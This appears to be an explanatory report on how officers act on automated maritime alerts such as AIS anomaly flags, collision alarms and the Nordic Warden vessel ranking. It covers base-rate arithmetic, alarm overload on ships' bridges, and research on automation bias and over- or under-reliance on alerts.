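# Human oversight of automated maritime alerts: automation bias, officer autonomy and responsibility

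## What are automated maritime alerts, and who acts on them?

An automated maritime alert is a message from software that a ship, a movement or a traffic situation needs attention. A ship's bridge may receive an alert about a possible collision, a shore centre about a vessel that has left its lane, and a naval headquarters about a tanker that has slowed down above an undersea cable. Some systems also produce a vessel ranking, which orders ships by a computed risk score so that the people on watch look at the highest-scoring ones first.

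Authorities use such software because their staff cannot watch every ship. In Britain, coastal radar covers only about 22 percent of the exclusive economic zone, the sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls the resources. In *Written evidence submitted by HM Government*, sent to a parliamentary committee in March 2025, the UK government concedes that heavy traffic makes it hard to catch every abnormal movement.

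A person usually decides what to do about an automated alert. That person may be the watch officer or master of a ship, an operator on shore, or a coastguard or naval officer. This report calls all of them officers because each has to judge the alert before anyone acts on it.

### One ship, from sensor to decision

Suppose a tanker is crossing the Baltic towards a power cable on the seabed. The first sign of it on shore is usually a radio signal from its Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, type, position, course and speed to other ships, aircraft and stations on land. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has required AIS since the end of 2004 on ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards on domestic voyages, and all passenger ships.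 IMO's *AIS transponders* says crews must keep it running at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System* (2024) lists fixed details that the message should also carry, such as the ship's name, call sign, length and beam. Software can check these details against other data. For example, a ship that reports a length of 90 metres but measures 240 on a satellite image is probably using a false identity.

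Everything in an AIS message comes from the ship itself. A crew can enter a false name, send a false position or switch the transmitter off. Crews can also have innocent reasons for switching it off. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks fishing fleets, quotes IMO guidelines that let a master turn AIS off when transmitting might endanger the ship. In February 2026, a group of mostly European states drafted a proposal to revise those guidelines (Council of the EU, *Revision of the Guidelines for the onboard operational use*, 2026). More than 2 million small fishing vessels hardly ever transmit, according to Vargas Poulsen's *Ask Global Fishing Watch* (2026).

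Radar and satellite images fill part of the gap because they need no cooperation from the ship, but shore radar has a short range and satellite images are noisy. Vargas Poulsen explains that at a resolution of three metres, a boat five to ten metres long covers only a few pixels, which a detector easily confuses with sun glint, a whitecap or another boat's wake.

Software then matches the signals. If a radar echo and an AIS position are close together and moving on the same course, it joins them into one track. An echo with no matching AIS position becomes a "dark" contact. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which runs an alert service for EU governments, combines AIS data from land stations and satellites with data from the trackers that fishing authorities require, the long-range position reports that ships send to governments, and ship detections from satellite images.

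The tanker now has a single track. A few miles short of the cable, it slows from twelve knots to seven, and the software flags it. An officer opens the track and looks for an ordinary explanation, such as engine trouble, bad weather or a wait for a pilot. The officer may call the ship by radio, look up its owner and past voyages, or ask a neighbouring country what its radar shows.

If no explanation for the alert turns up, the response begins. In the Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF), a British-led group of ten northern European countries, a report of unusual activity typically leads to secure contact between headquarters and the countries involved. Closer surveillance often follows, with a ship or aircraft if necessary, according to the JEF's *NORDIC WARDEN enhances protection of critical undersea infrastructure* (2024). Boarding is the most forceful response. On the bridge of a nearby ferry,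 the same chain of sensor, software and judgement leads to a helm order to steer clear.

### How a flag arises

Alerts mostly concern one of five kinds of anomaly:

- Route deviation: a ship leaves the path that ships of its kind usually follow.
- Unexpected activity: it drifts, turns sharply, changes speed or meets another ship in a place where ships seldom do so.
- Close approach: two ships, or a ship and a shoal, are about to come too near each other.
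- Zone entry: a ship crosses a line that someone has drawn on the chart, for instance around a cable or a wind farm.
- AIS silence: the signal stops where receivers ought to pick it up.

The simplest way to detect any of these is with a rule. In EMSA's service, which has run since 2015, the user picks a behaviour, draws an area and chooses who should be alerted. One of 50 algorithms then checks the incoming positions, and an alert goes out within about 15 minutes, according to EMSA's *Automated Behaviour Monitoring* (2024). An earlier EMSA leaflet with the same title describes the system as "rule-based". A ship at ten knots covers two and a half nautical miles in 15 minutes, so the delay matters little in a smuggling investigation but a good deal if the ship is about to cross a cable.

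Collision alerts also apply rules, but to the result of a geometric calculation. They use the closest point of approach, which Orca AI, a company that sells collision-avoidance systems, defines as the minimum distance between a vessel and another object on the current course and speed. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own and v its relative velocity. The two ships are closest after a time t = −(r·v)/|v|², when the distance between them is |r + vt|. Suppose a ship is six miles ahead and 0.3 miles to one side, on the opposite course, and both ships are making 15 knots. They close at 30 knots, so they pass in 12 minutes at 0.3 miles. The alarm sounds if the officer has set it for anything under half a mile within 15 minutes. The formula assumes that neither ship turns, so it doesn't account for an officer's knowledge that the other ship always alters course at the next buoy.

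Statistical models compare each ship with normal traffic instead of a fixed limit. If tankers in a certain lane average 12 knots, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the tanker at 7 knots is (12 − 7)/1.5, or about 3.3, standard deviations below the average. A system with a threshold of three will flag it. Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* that early anomaly detection mostly worked this way, building a mathematical model of normal data and testing new observations against it. They write about ship machinery, but the method also applies to ship tracks. It has the same weakness there, because rare behaviour is often harmless. For example, a gale slows every ship in the lane, and a model that doesn't account for the weather will flag them all.

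Learned models can detect unusual combinations that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as a speed that is normal for a trawler but odd for a tanker on that heading. Engineers train a neural network on months of ordinary tracks until it can reproduce them, or predict a ship's next position from the previous ones. The size of the network's error on a new track becomes the anomaly score. However, the officer gets this score without an explanation. Partly for that reason, shore traffic centres had hardly adopted such models by 2023. Their operators mostly used speed limits, anchor watches and zone alarms.

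Language models have recently added written explanations to these outputs. An analyst can give a model a ship's track, ownership records, port calls and intelligence reports, and ask for a paragraph on why the ship deserves attention. The paragraph is quick to read but can be harder to check than a number. The officer can check a deviation of 3.3 by looking up the speed behind it, but a fluent sentence may combine a solid fact with a guess or a fabrication without showing which is which.

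To rank ships, software has to combine several such signals into one score. The simplest method is a weighted sum, which might assign 40 points for AIS silence near a cable, 30 for unusual slowing and 20 for an owner with a record of evading sanctions. The weights reflect someone's view of what is dangerous, and changing them can reorder the list even if no ship has behaved differently.

### The bridge, the traffic centre and the command

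Officers on the bridge have little time to act. In the head-on meeting above, they have 12 minutes from six miles apart, and in crowded waters they may have to deal with several ships at once under the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. But they also have the best evidence of anyone in the system, because they can often see the other ship's lights and heading through the window and can call it by radio. Missing a danger can kill people, while an unnecessary turn usually delays the ship by a few minutes, unless it puts the ship in the way of a third vessel.

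A Vessel Traffic Service (VTS) is a shore centre that monitors and informs ships in busy waters. Its operators follow many ships at a time using AIS, radar, radio and often cameras. Detection software has made almost no use of voice radio, so operators can have information that the software lacks. For example, an operator who has just heard a captain report engine trouble knows why that ship is drifting, while the software detects only that it is drifting.

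The time available to respond to an alert varies widely. The bulk carrier *Julietta D.*, adrift off the Dutch coast in January 2022, hit an oil tanker after 13 minutes, part of a wind farm after 49, and a platform under construction after just over four hours. The operator on shore also cannot steer the ship. According to IMO's *Vessel Traffic Services*, IMO's original guidelines left decisions on navigation and manoeuvring with the master, so a correct alert on shore helps only if it reaches someone on board who acts on it. A false alert leads to an unnecessary radio call and takes up some of the crew's attention.

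Coastguard and naval commands often have hours, and sometimes days, to decide how to respond to an alert. They can wait for a satellite pass, ask allies or send an aircraft to look. Missing a real threat and acting on a false one can both do serious harm. In December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor for 60 miles across the Baltic and damaged a power cable and four data cables, Computer Weekly reported. At ten knots that distance takes five or six hours, so a timely alert could have helped. Acting on a false alert can put armed people aboard another country's ship, which nearly happened to a Chinese vessel in 2026.

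In this third setting, even a correct identification may not settle what to do about a ship. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2026), an MP told the armed forces minister, Al Carns, that 63 sanctioned Russian vessels had passed through British territorial waters since March. Carns agreed that British forces had stopped none of them. He said that each ship's legal position depended on its flag and the waters it was in, and that a bad precedent could rebound on shipping elsewhere. Officials already knew which ships these were, so a better ranking would not have resolved the concerns that held them up.

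### Nordic Warden

Nordic Warden, a Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF) operation to protect undersea cables and pipelines, is an example of vessel ranking in such a command. In June 2024 the name referred to four weeks of patrols, in which member countries used 28 ships and 6 aircraft, shared 99 intelligence reports and tracked 33 vessels of interest, according to the JEF's *JEF Response Option NORDIC WARDEN* (2024). In January 2025, after the Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia was damaged, the British government announced a "reaction system" under the same name, which it said the JEF had first tried out the previous summer.

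The UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats* describes software that uses AI to assess data from AIS and other sources and calculate the risk each vessel poses as it enters one of 22 areas of interest between the English Channel and the Baltic. When the software finds a potential risk, it follows the ship in real time and immediately sends a warning to JEF members and NATO allies.

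People act on the alerts. Forces News' *UK-led Nordic Warden system activated to track threats after undersea cable damage* reports that staff from all ten countries work together at the JEF's headquarters in Northwood, near London, which coordinates the warships, aircraft and troops that respond to threats. During the 2024 patrols each country kept command of its own ships and aircraft, so a national authority must agree before a frigate is sent to investigate a high score.

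The UK government says that specific ships of Russia's "shadow fleet", the tankers that Russia uses to get around sanctions, are already registered in the system for close monitoring. It does not say whether registration raises a ship's score. If it does, an officer who knows a ship's reputation may mistake its high score for separate evidence when both reflect the same information.

Neither the announcement nor the government's evidence to Parliament gives any figures for the system's accuracy, such as the share of warnings that proved right, the number of false alarms or the number of ships the software missed. The figures from June 2024 measure activity, and don't show how many of the 33 vessels posed a threat or whether software or people picked them out. Accuracy would also be difficult for the people running the system to measure. If a patrol ship responds to a warning about a tanker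 and the tanker sails on without incident, the patrol may have deterred sabotage, or none may have been planned.

### What the machine takes over

Since about 2000, human factors researchers have divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. The more of this work the machine does, the higher the degree of automation. Maritime alert systems work mostly in the first two stages.

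| Stage | Collision alert on a bridge | EMSA's alert service | Nordic Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software reads radar and AIS; the officer also looks outside | Software merges AIS, satellite and other tracking data | Software draws on AIS and other sources |
| Analysing it | Software computes the closest point of approach | Software tests tracks for the behaviour the user chose | Software calculates each ship's risk |
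| Choosing | The officer, in some systems with a suggested manoeuvre | The national authority | JEF staff and national governments |
| Acting | The crew | The national authority | Software sends the warning; ships and aircraft respond |

The line between analysing and choosing is less firm than it looks in the table. If officers only have time for the top twenty ships on a list of four hundred, the ranking in practice rules out the other 380 without any human judging them. Overruling a flag is much easier for an officer than catching a missing one, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look at an unflagged ship.

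Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants, can produce two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert although other evidence contradicts it. Suppose the software reports that a ship has gone dark near a cable, but coastal radar shows it at anchor in its usual place, probably with a broken transmitter. An officer who has the radar picture and still sends a patrol boat makes a commission error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose a cable company telephones about a fault while a ship in the area is dragging its anchor at normal speed with its AIS on. An officer who looks no further because the alert list shows nothing unusual there makes an omission error.

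Officers who distrust every alert will miss ships too, because they will ignore correct alerts. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the software when it is right and not when it is wrong. How often an officer agrees with the software is a poor measure of this. If 90 of 100 alerts are correct, two officers could each accept 90, with the first rejecting only the 10 false alerts and the second rejecting 10 correct ones and acting on all the false ones. Both would agree with the software equally often, but only the first would improve on its accuracy.

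## How often is an alert right, and how many can an officer check?

If 90 of 100 alerts are correct, an officer who accepts most of them will do well. Software that searches for rare threats is unlikely to reach that share, because nearly every ship it examines is innocent and even a low error rate produces many false alerts.

### The base-rate calculation

The share of alerts that are right, known as the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on three numbers. The base rate p is the share of all ships observed that really are a problem. The detection rate d is the share of problem ships that the software flags, and the false alarm rate f is the share of innocent ships that it flags. Then:

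PPV = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

The numerator is the correct flags and the denominator is all flags, both as shares of total traffic.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 ships cross a sea area in a month and 10 of them are real threats, a base rate of 0.1 percent. The software catches 90 percent of the threats, so it flags 9 and misses one. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,990 ships, which is about 100. The officer therefore receives about 109 flags, of which 9 are right, a positive predictive value of about 8 percent. If each check takes 15 minutes, checking every flag takes about 27 hours.

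A ship flagged by this software is probably innocent, but it is still far more likely to be a threat than the ships around it. Before a flag, the odds that a given ship is a threat are 1 to 999. The software flags 90 percent of threats and 1 percent of innocent ships, so a flag multiplies those odds by 90, raising them to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11.

Even if the software detected every threat, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 8 to 9 percent. For half the alerts to be right, the software could wrongly flag only 9 of the 9,990 innocent ships. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.09 percent, about one-eleventh of the rate in the example.

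Authorities can also raise the base rate by watching a smaller group of ships. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 ships pass close to a cable, and 8 of the 10 threats are among them. If the error rates stayed the same, the software would flag about 7 threats and 5 innocent ships, so nearly 60 percent of its alerts would be right. However, nobody would be watching for the other two threats.

### Moving the threshold

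Most detectors compute a score, and someone has to choose the threshold score that triggers an alert. If the scores of innocent ships follow a bell curve and those of threats follow a curve of the same width, centred 3.6 standard deviations higher, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the innocent average reproduces the example. Other thresholds give the results below.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Threats flagged, of 10 | Innocent ships flagged, of 9,990 | Share of alerts that are right |
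|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 2.33 | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| 3.00 | 7.3 | 13 | 35% |
| 3.21 | 6.5 | 7 | 50% |

With a stricter threshold, half the alerts are right, but the software misses about a third of the threats. Catching nine threats while keeping half the alerts right would take a detector whose scores separate threats from non-threats more widely.

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a check costs 500 euros and catching a threat in time saves 5 million, a check is worth its cost whenever the chance of a threat is above 1 in 10,000. On those figures, even the loosest setting in the table is worthwhile if there is time for a thousand checks.

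### Time for twenty checks

Usually nobody checks every flagged ship. Suppose the officer can check 20. Taking the 109 flags in the order they arrived, the officer would find one or two of the threats on average. If the same detector's scores are used to rank the ships, the top 20 will contain about seven. The other three threats rank below twentieth and go unchecked, although two of them scored high enough to be flagged.

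When alerts are ranked, the threshold depends on how many the officer has time to check. If traffic and threats both double, 20 checks will find about 60 percent of the threats instead of 72 percent, even with the same software. A staff shortage also lowers the share of threats found.

A ranking also always has a top twenty, even in a month with no threats, whereas a fixed threshold can leave the list empty on a quiet day. An officer can't tell from rank alone whether the ship in first place has an 80 percent chance of being a threat or a 2 percent chance. The most suspicious ship isn't necessarily the most important one to check, either. A 5 percent chance that a ship will cut a power cable may deserve a check before a 30 percent chance that another is fishing illegally.

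### What detectors have achieved in tests

Developers often report accuracy, the share of all cases that the software classifies correctly. This number is close to useless for rare threats. The software in the example makes about 101 mistakes in 10,000 ships, so it is about 99 percent accurate. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate, even though it would miss all 10 threats.

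The share of alerts that are right in a test also depends on the mix of threats and innocent ships. If developers tested the same software on equal numbers of each, 99 percent of its alerts would be right. At sea, with one threat per thousand ships, the figure would fall to 8 percent.

Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance*, had about 4 billion AIS messages that Norwegian satellites collected in 2020, but no record of which gaps in the messages were deliberate. So they trained a neural network to predict, from a ship's last 25 messages, whether the satellites would receive another within ten minutes, which they could check against the data. When the network predicts a message and none arrives, the system raises an alert.

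The network answered that question correctly at least 99.5 percent of the time. The positive predictive value of 99.6 percent in the researchers' table is the share of expected messages that arrived, and the alerts are the other 0.4 percent. Out of 2.25 million tracks that fell silent, the system flagged 8,868. The researchers could not tell how many of those ships had really switched off their transmitters, so the rate of false alerts is unknown. The detector can evidently find real cases, though. One convincing group of flagged tracks came from about 50 fishing vessels that had repeatedly gone silent beside Argentina's exclusive economic zone, a pattern that the conservation group Oceana also reported in 2021.

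Murray, Bellingmo and colleagues (2023), in *Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection for Safe Autonomous Ship Operations*, also lacked labelled cases. They trained four networks on a year of AIS tracks from the Oslofjord, to help shore operators who will supervise autonomous barges there, and judged the results by eye. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors in the training data. This kind of threshold flags about one stretch of track in a hundred whether or not anything is wrong, and on routes where almost all traffic was normal, it flagged normal behaviour. The stretches were ten minutes long and overlapped, so a two-hour passage contained more than a hundred of them. A ship's chance of at least one false flag could therefore be well above 1 percent.

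The best of the four networks also flagged many ships where pilots board. Ships routinely slow down and leave the lane there, although this is unusual in the fjord as a whole. Murray and colleagues suggest disregarding such alerts when a ship has reported that it is picking up or dropping off a pilot.

### Why innocent ships look suspicious

Missing AIS signals are harder to explain than a pilot stop. A typical transponder reaches only 20 to 40 kilometres, so in the open sea authorities depend on satellites. A satellite receives messages from ships across a huge area, and these collide because each radio channel has only about 2,200 time slots a minute. Bad weather and gaps between satellite passes cause further losses. In the January 2020 data that Bernabé and colleagues used, half of all messages came within 52 seconds of the same ship's previous one, but one in twenty followed a gap of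 more than an hour.

Waiting longer before raising an alert filters out many of these gaps. In the researchers' data, about ten times as many tracks fell silent for a minute as for an hour. But waiting also gives a smuggler or saboteur more time, and the satellite data could already be up to 96 minutes old when it reached the ground. The researchers chose a ten-minute wait after talking to specialists.

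Some ships lawfully switch off AIS, which IMO's guidelines allow when transmitting would endanger the ship. In 2026 this became common in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. In April MSCIO (2026), a European maritime security centre, advised merchant ships to use AIS according to company policy. In July the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which advises shipping in the region, reported that a notable portion of vessels were passing through the strait with AIS off. In August JMIC warned that ships with AIS on could expect radio calls ordering them towards the route that Iran controlled. An alert for AIS silence has little value there because so many innocent ships have good reason to switch AIS off.

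Interference with satellite navigation creates a different kind of false alert. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the ship's receiver can't compute its position. Spoofing replaces them with stronger false signals, so the receiver computes a wrong position without any sign of trouble. The ship's AIS then broadcasts that position to everyone nearby, which causes what Todd Humphreys, director of the Radionavigation Laboratory, calls "just chaos on your electronic chart display" (Radionavigation Laboratory, *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

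In the first eight days of the war, interference affected 2,694 vessels in 3,719 incidents that typically lasted seven to eight hours, according to Lloyd's List's *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise*. In November 2026, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that interference was still affecting up to 1,000 ships a day near Hormuz.

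Interference also occurs far from that war. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes jamming over the Baltic that an analyst traced to a ship whose own tracker was off. In the worst areas, more than 10 percent of aircraft had trouble, but the map of the episode is based on aircraft data and does not show how many ships lost their position. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that seven ships had trouble while approaching Long Beach on one night in January 2026.

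Software can easily reject some false positions. In May 2026, about 120 ships appeared on tracking maps in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, with speeds of nearly 50 knots but positions that did not change, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026). A rule that ships cannot sail on land will catch these. Believable false tracks are harder to reject. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports that interference made ships appear to sail in straight lines towards Hormuz when they were not. In BIMCO's *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), shipping associations warn that attackers have also put fake AIS echoes of ships that do not exist near a vessel's course to make it turn or change speed. They tell crews to rely first on radar and their own eyes.

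Interference can produce hundreds of false alerts in an afternoon, so the illustrative false alarm rate of 1 percent, which treats them as arriving steadily, is too simple. Lloyd's List counted 559 affected vessels on 7 March. If a system had flagged them all, an officer with time for 20 checks could have looked at fewer than 4 percent. Even a small disturbance can distort a ranking. If AIS silence near a cable earns more points than unusual slowing, and a faulty receiver loses the signals of 25 innocent ships, all 25 would rank above a ship that had only slowed down and would fill the whole list of 20.

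### The alarm load on board

On a ship's bridge, an officer's minute-by-minute attention limits how many alerts they can check. The most detailed measurements come from Lloyd's Register, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. In *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, Schliemann-Haug (2024) surveyed 65 watchkeeping officers (31 navigators and 34 engineers) on 15 ships. Observers also recorded every alarm by hand on the bridges of two modern passenger ships of the same design.

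A voyage between Minorca and Mallorca produced 352 alarms in just under 16 hours, and a similar voyage in the Canary Islands produced 105. A night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar produced 163 in 2 hours and 41 minutes, peaking at 74 an hour, or one every 49 seconds. Afterwards the officers guessed that there had been 50 to 70. They had mostly been looking out of the window while a quartermaster went round muting the alarms.

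Over the two longer voyages, alarms averaged 9.5 an hour in the open sea, 18.3 near the coast and 27.9 in confined waters. On three passenger ships some twenty years earlier, the rates were 3.2, 10.8 and 26.2. Alarms are most frequent in confined waters, where officers most need to concentrate, but the rate has grown most, proportionally, in the open sea.

Alarm thresholds probably explain part of the gap between the two voyages, though the ports and traffic also differed. The ship with 352 alarms used the radar and electronic chart settings that company policy prescribed, while the captain of the other ship had ordered more relaxed ones. On one of the world's largest cruise ships, the captain reported an average of 196 audible navigation alarms a day. During arrivals, an alarm warning that the ship was leaving its planned route corridor went off every 10 or 15 seconds.

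When asked about their ten most typical alarms, the officers said that 29 percent required action, 21 percent made them watch something more closely, 27 percent gave useful information, and 23 percent were read and quickly forgotten. Even so, 84 percent of the officers called all or most alarms useful. A correct alarm can still be unnecessary, such as when the chart system warns that the ship is entering a marked area that the officer planned to enter. During a major fault or demanding operation, 46 percent of the officers said that they always or mostly had to accept alarms without time to read and understand them.

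These figures cover all alarms, including those for fire detection and machinery, not only warnings about other ships. The sample had no container ships, bulk carriers or crude oil tankers. The researchers chose ships for their good safety performance, so conditions on other ships may be worse. Schliemann-Haug cautions that seafarers on insecure contracts may not feel free to criticise.

Newer measurements come from engine rooms. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) analysed more than 40 million logged events from 11 ships. One cruise ship averaged about 2,500 machinery alarms a day, and the worst peak on any ship was 4,691 in ten minutes. An industrial standard, IEC 62682, recommends at most ten alarms in ten minutes, and none of the ships met it. Engineers again greatly underestimated the number of alarms. Lloyd's Register's *How the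 maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* reports that engineers on one large cruise ship estimated 22 an hour, while the logs recorded 105. Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* covers the final results, published in January 2026, in which fewer than half the ships stayed below a recommended 30 alarms an hour.

Much of this load would be easy to remove. The ten most frequent alarms made up between 12 and 90 percent of the total, depending on the ship. On one cruise ship, the spa pool's treatment plant set off 97,215 alarms in a year. Removing such frequent alarms would save officers some time and might also help them respond better to real ones, since frequent false alarms change how people respond.

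### Accuracy in service

An operator can calculate a working system's positive predictive value only if it knows how the checks turned out. Few operators publish these results, and Nordic Warden's have not. Even a complete record would leave some uncertainty. If officers check 100 alerts, confirm 8, find an innocent explanation for 62 and never resolve the other 30, the true share of correct alerts could be anywhere from 8 to 38 percent.

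Missed threats are harder still to count, because officers seldom check ships the system hasn't flagged. Random checks help only a little when threats are rare. In the example, there is one threat among 9,891 unflagged ships, and an officer who picked 200 of them at random would have a 2 percent chance of including it. An operator may not learn of a missed threat until a cable fails.

Figures from companies that sell tracking or detection are unverified until others can see how the companies produced them. Even counts of jammed ships differ. Lloyd's List, whose parent company sells vessel data, counted 283 affected ships on the first day of the war and 559 on 7 March. Marina Civil's *GNSS disruption causing navigational challenges in the Strait of Hormuz*, drawing on reports from other tracking firms, gives more than 1,100 in a single day in early March. The firms may cover different areas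 or define interference differently. To judge a seller's claim of 95 percent accuracy, a buyer would also need to know the base rate in the test, the false alarm rate per ship and who decided which alerts were right.

Bernabé and colleagues propose using the coastguard's findings on false alerts to further train their detector. That would help with the kinds of ships that officers already check. The findings would not cover ships that the detector ranks too low for anyone to look at, unless officers also used some of their twenty checks on ships that are not on the list.

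## Why do people follow wrong alerts and miss what the machine misses?

In the example of 10,000 ships, 100 of the 109 flags were false and one threat got no flag. An officer can improve on the software only by rejecting false flags or noticing the threat it missed. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do both, at first in flight simulators and more recently with doctors using AI.

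### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without an automated monitoring aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. For half of them, the aid announced these events and which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid made mistakes, and said that the gauges and the map were always right.

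The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on the other 6.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the 6 unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the 6 wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

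The aid still helped over the whole session. It led to about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about 6 fewer when it was wrong. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only for the events the aid got wrong.

### Why people stop looking

One proposed explanation is that people follow alerts to save effort. Opening a ship's track takes time, which an officer can save by accepting the alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models use security software, summarises findings that explanations of an AI's advice can increase people's over-reliance on it, but reduce over-reliance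 when checking the advice is easy compared with doing the task alone.

People may also treat the machine as an authority and discount contrary evidence they have seen. In the annotation experiment, people with a favourable attitude to AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. Skitka's students made more errors of both kinds if they believed following the aid made them more accurate.

Sharing responsibility could have a similar effect, because an officer may come to treat the software as a colleague who is already keeping watch. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as when they worked alone. In her own experiment, the students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors.

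An officer can also miss an unflagged ship without trusting the software, because flags and other work draw attention away from the raw radar picture. Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency, or poor monitoring of a machine, occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention.

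These explanations make different predictions about what people do when they can already see the contrary evidence. People who defer to the machine as an authority should still favour it, while those who follow it because they haven't looked at anything else should no longer do so. Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined piloting an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

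In the aircraft scenario, the average choice was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), and most students chose the more reliable source. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. These averages hide individual differences, as some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to check other evidence. The test was easy, since the students had no other work to do and knew exactly how reliable each source was, which officers seldom know.

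In the car and power plant scenarios, when one source recommended action and the other recommended doing nothing, students also leaned towards action, whichever source recommended it. An alert nearly always calls for action, so some apparent deference to machines may be a preference for doing something. In the car scenario, this preference disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood. If officers behave in the same way, the preference should be stronger on a bridge, where acting usually has little downside, than in a command considering a boarding.

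Failure to check explains only some of these errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that some "remembered" seeing evidence that had not been there, so they may have believed that they had checked. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers did not assign that feeling at random, so these pilots may simply have been more careful people.

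The evidence on workload also gives the attention account only mixed support. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes conflicting results on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggests the effect depends on the task. The students in Skitka's experiment found the work equally hard with and without the aid, and those who had it were no better at their main task, following a target with a joystick. If they saved effort by not checking the gauges, they did not noticeably put it into following the target.

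Omission and commission errors probably have partly different causes. In a second experiment, Skitka taught some students about both kinds of error before they started. These students made fewer commission errors than the others but just as many omission errors. They could not learn from the training when or where to look for an event that the aid had missed.

### Experts and second watchkeepers

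In some studies, professional experience reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting ratings. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

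Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. These drops overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of right ones. The researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong, and a real system might be wrong much less often.

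Experience may not be enough on a ship's bridge either. In *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), only 30 percent of 60 seafarers in a simulator noticed that a faulty compass was slowly taking their ship off course under autopilot.

Skitka's second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs did no better on either omission or commission errors. On average, students and pairs missed 1.85 of 6 unannounced events, or nearly a third. If two people each missed a third independently, both would miss the same event only about a tenth of the time. The second student in each pair was distracted by multiplication problems, but a second officer on a bridge often has other work too, and both officers may be looking at the same alert list.

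### False alarms and silence

People can also trust a machine too little. According to *Trusting the Tool*, false alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated aid. Stress can have the same result. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

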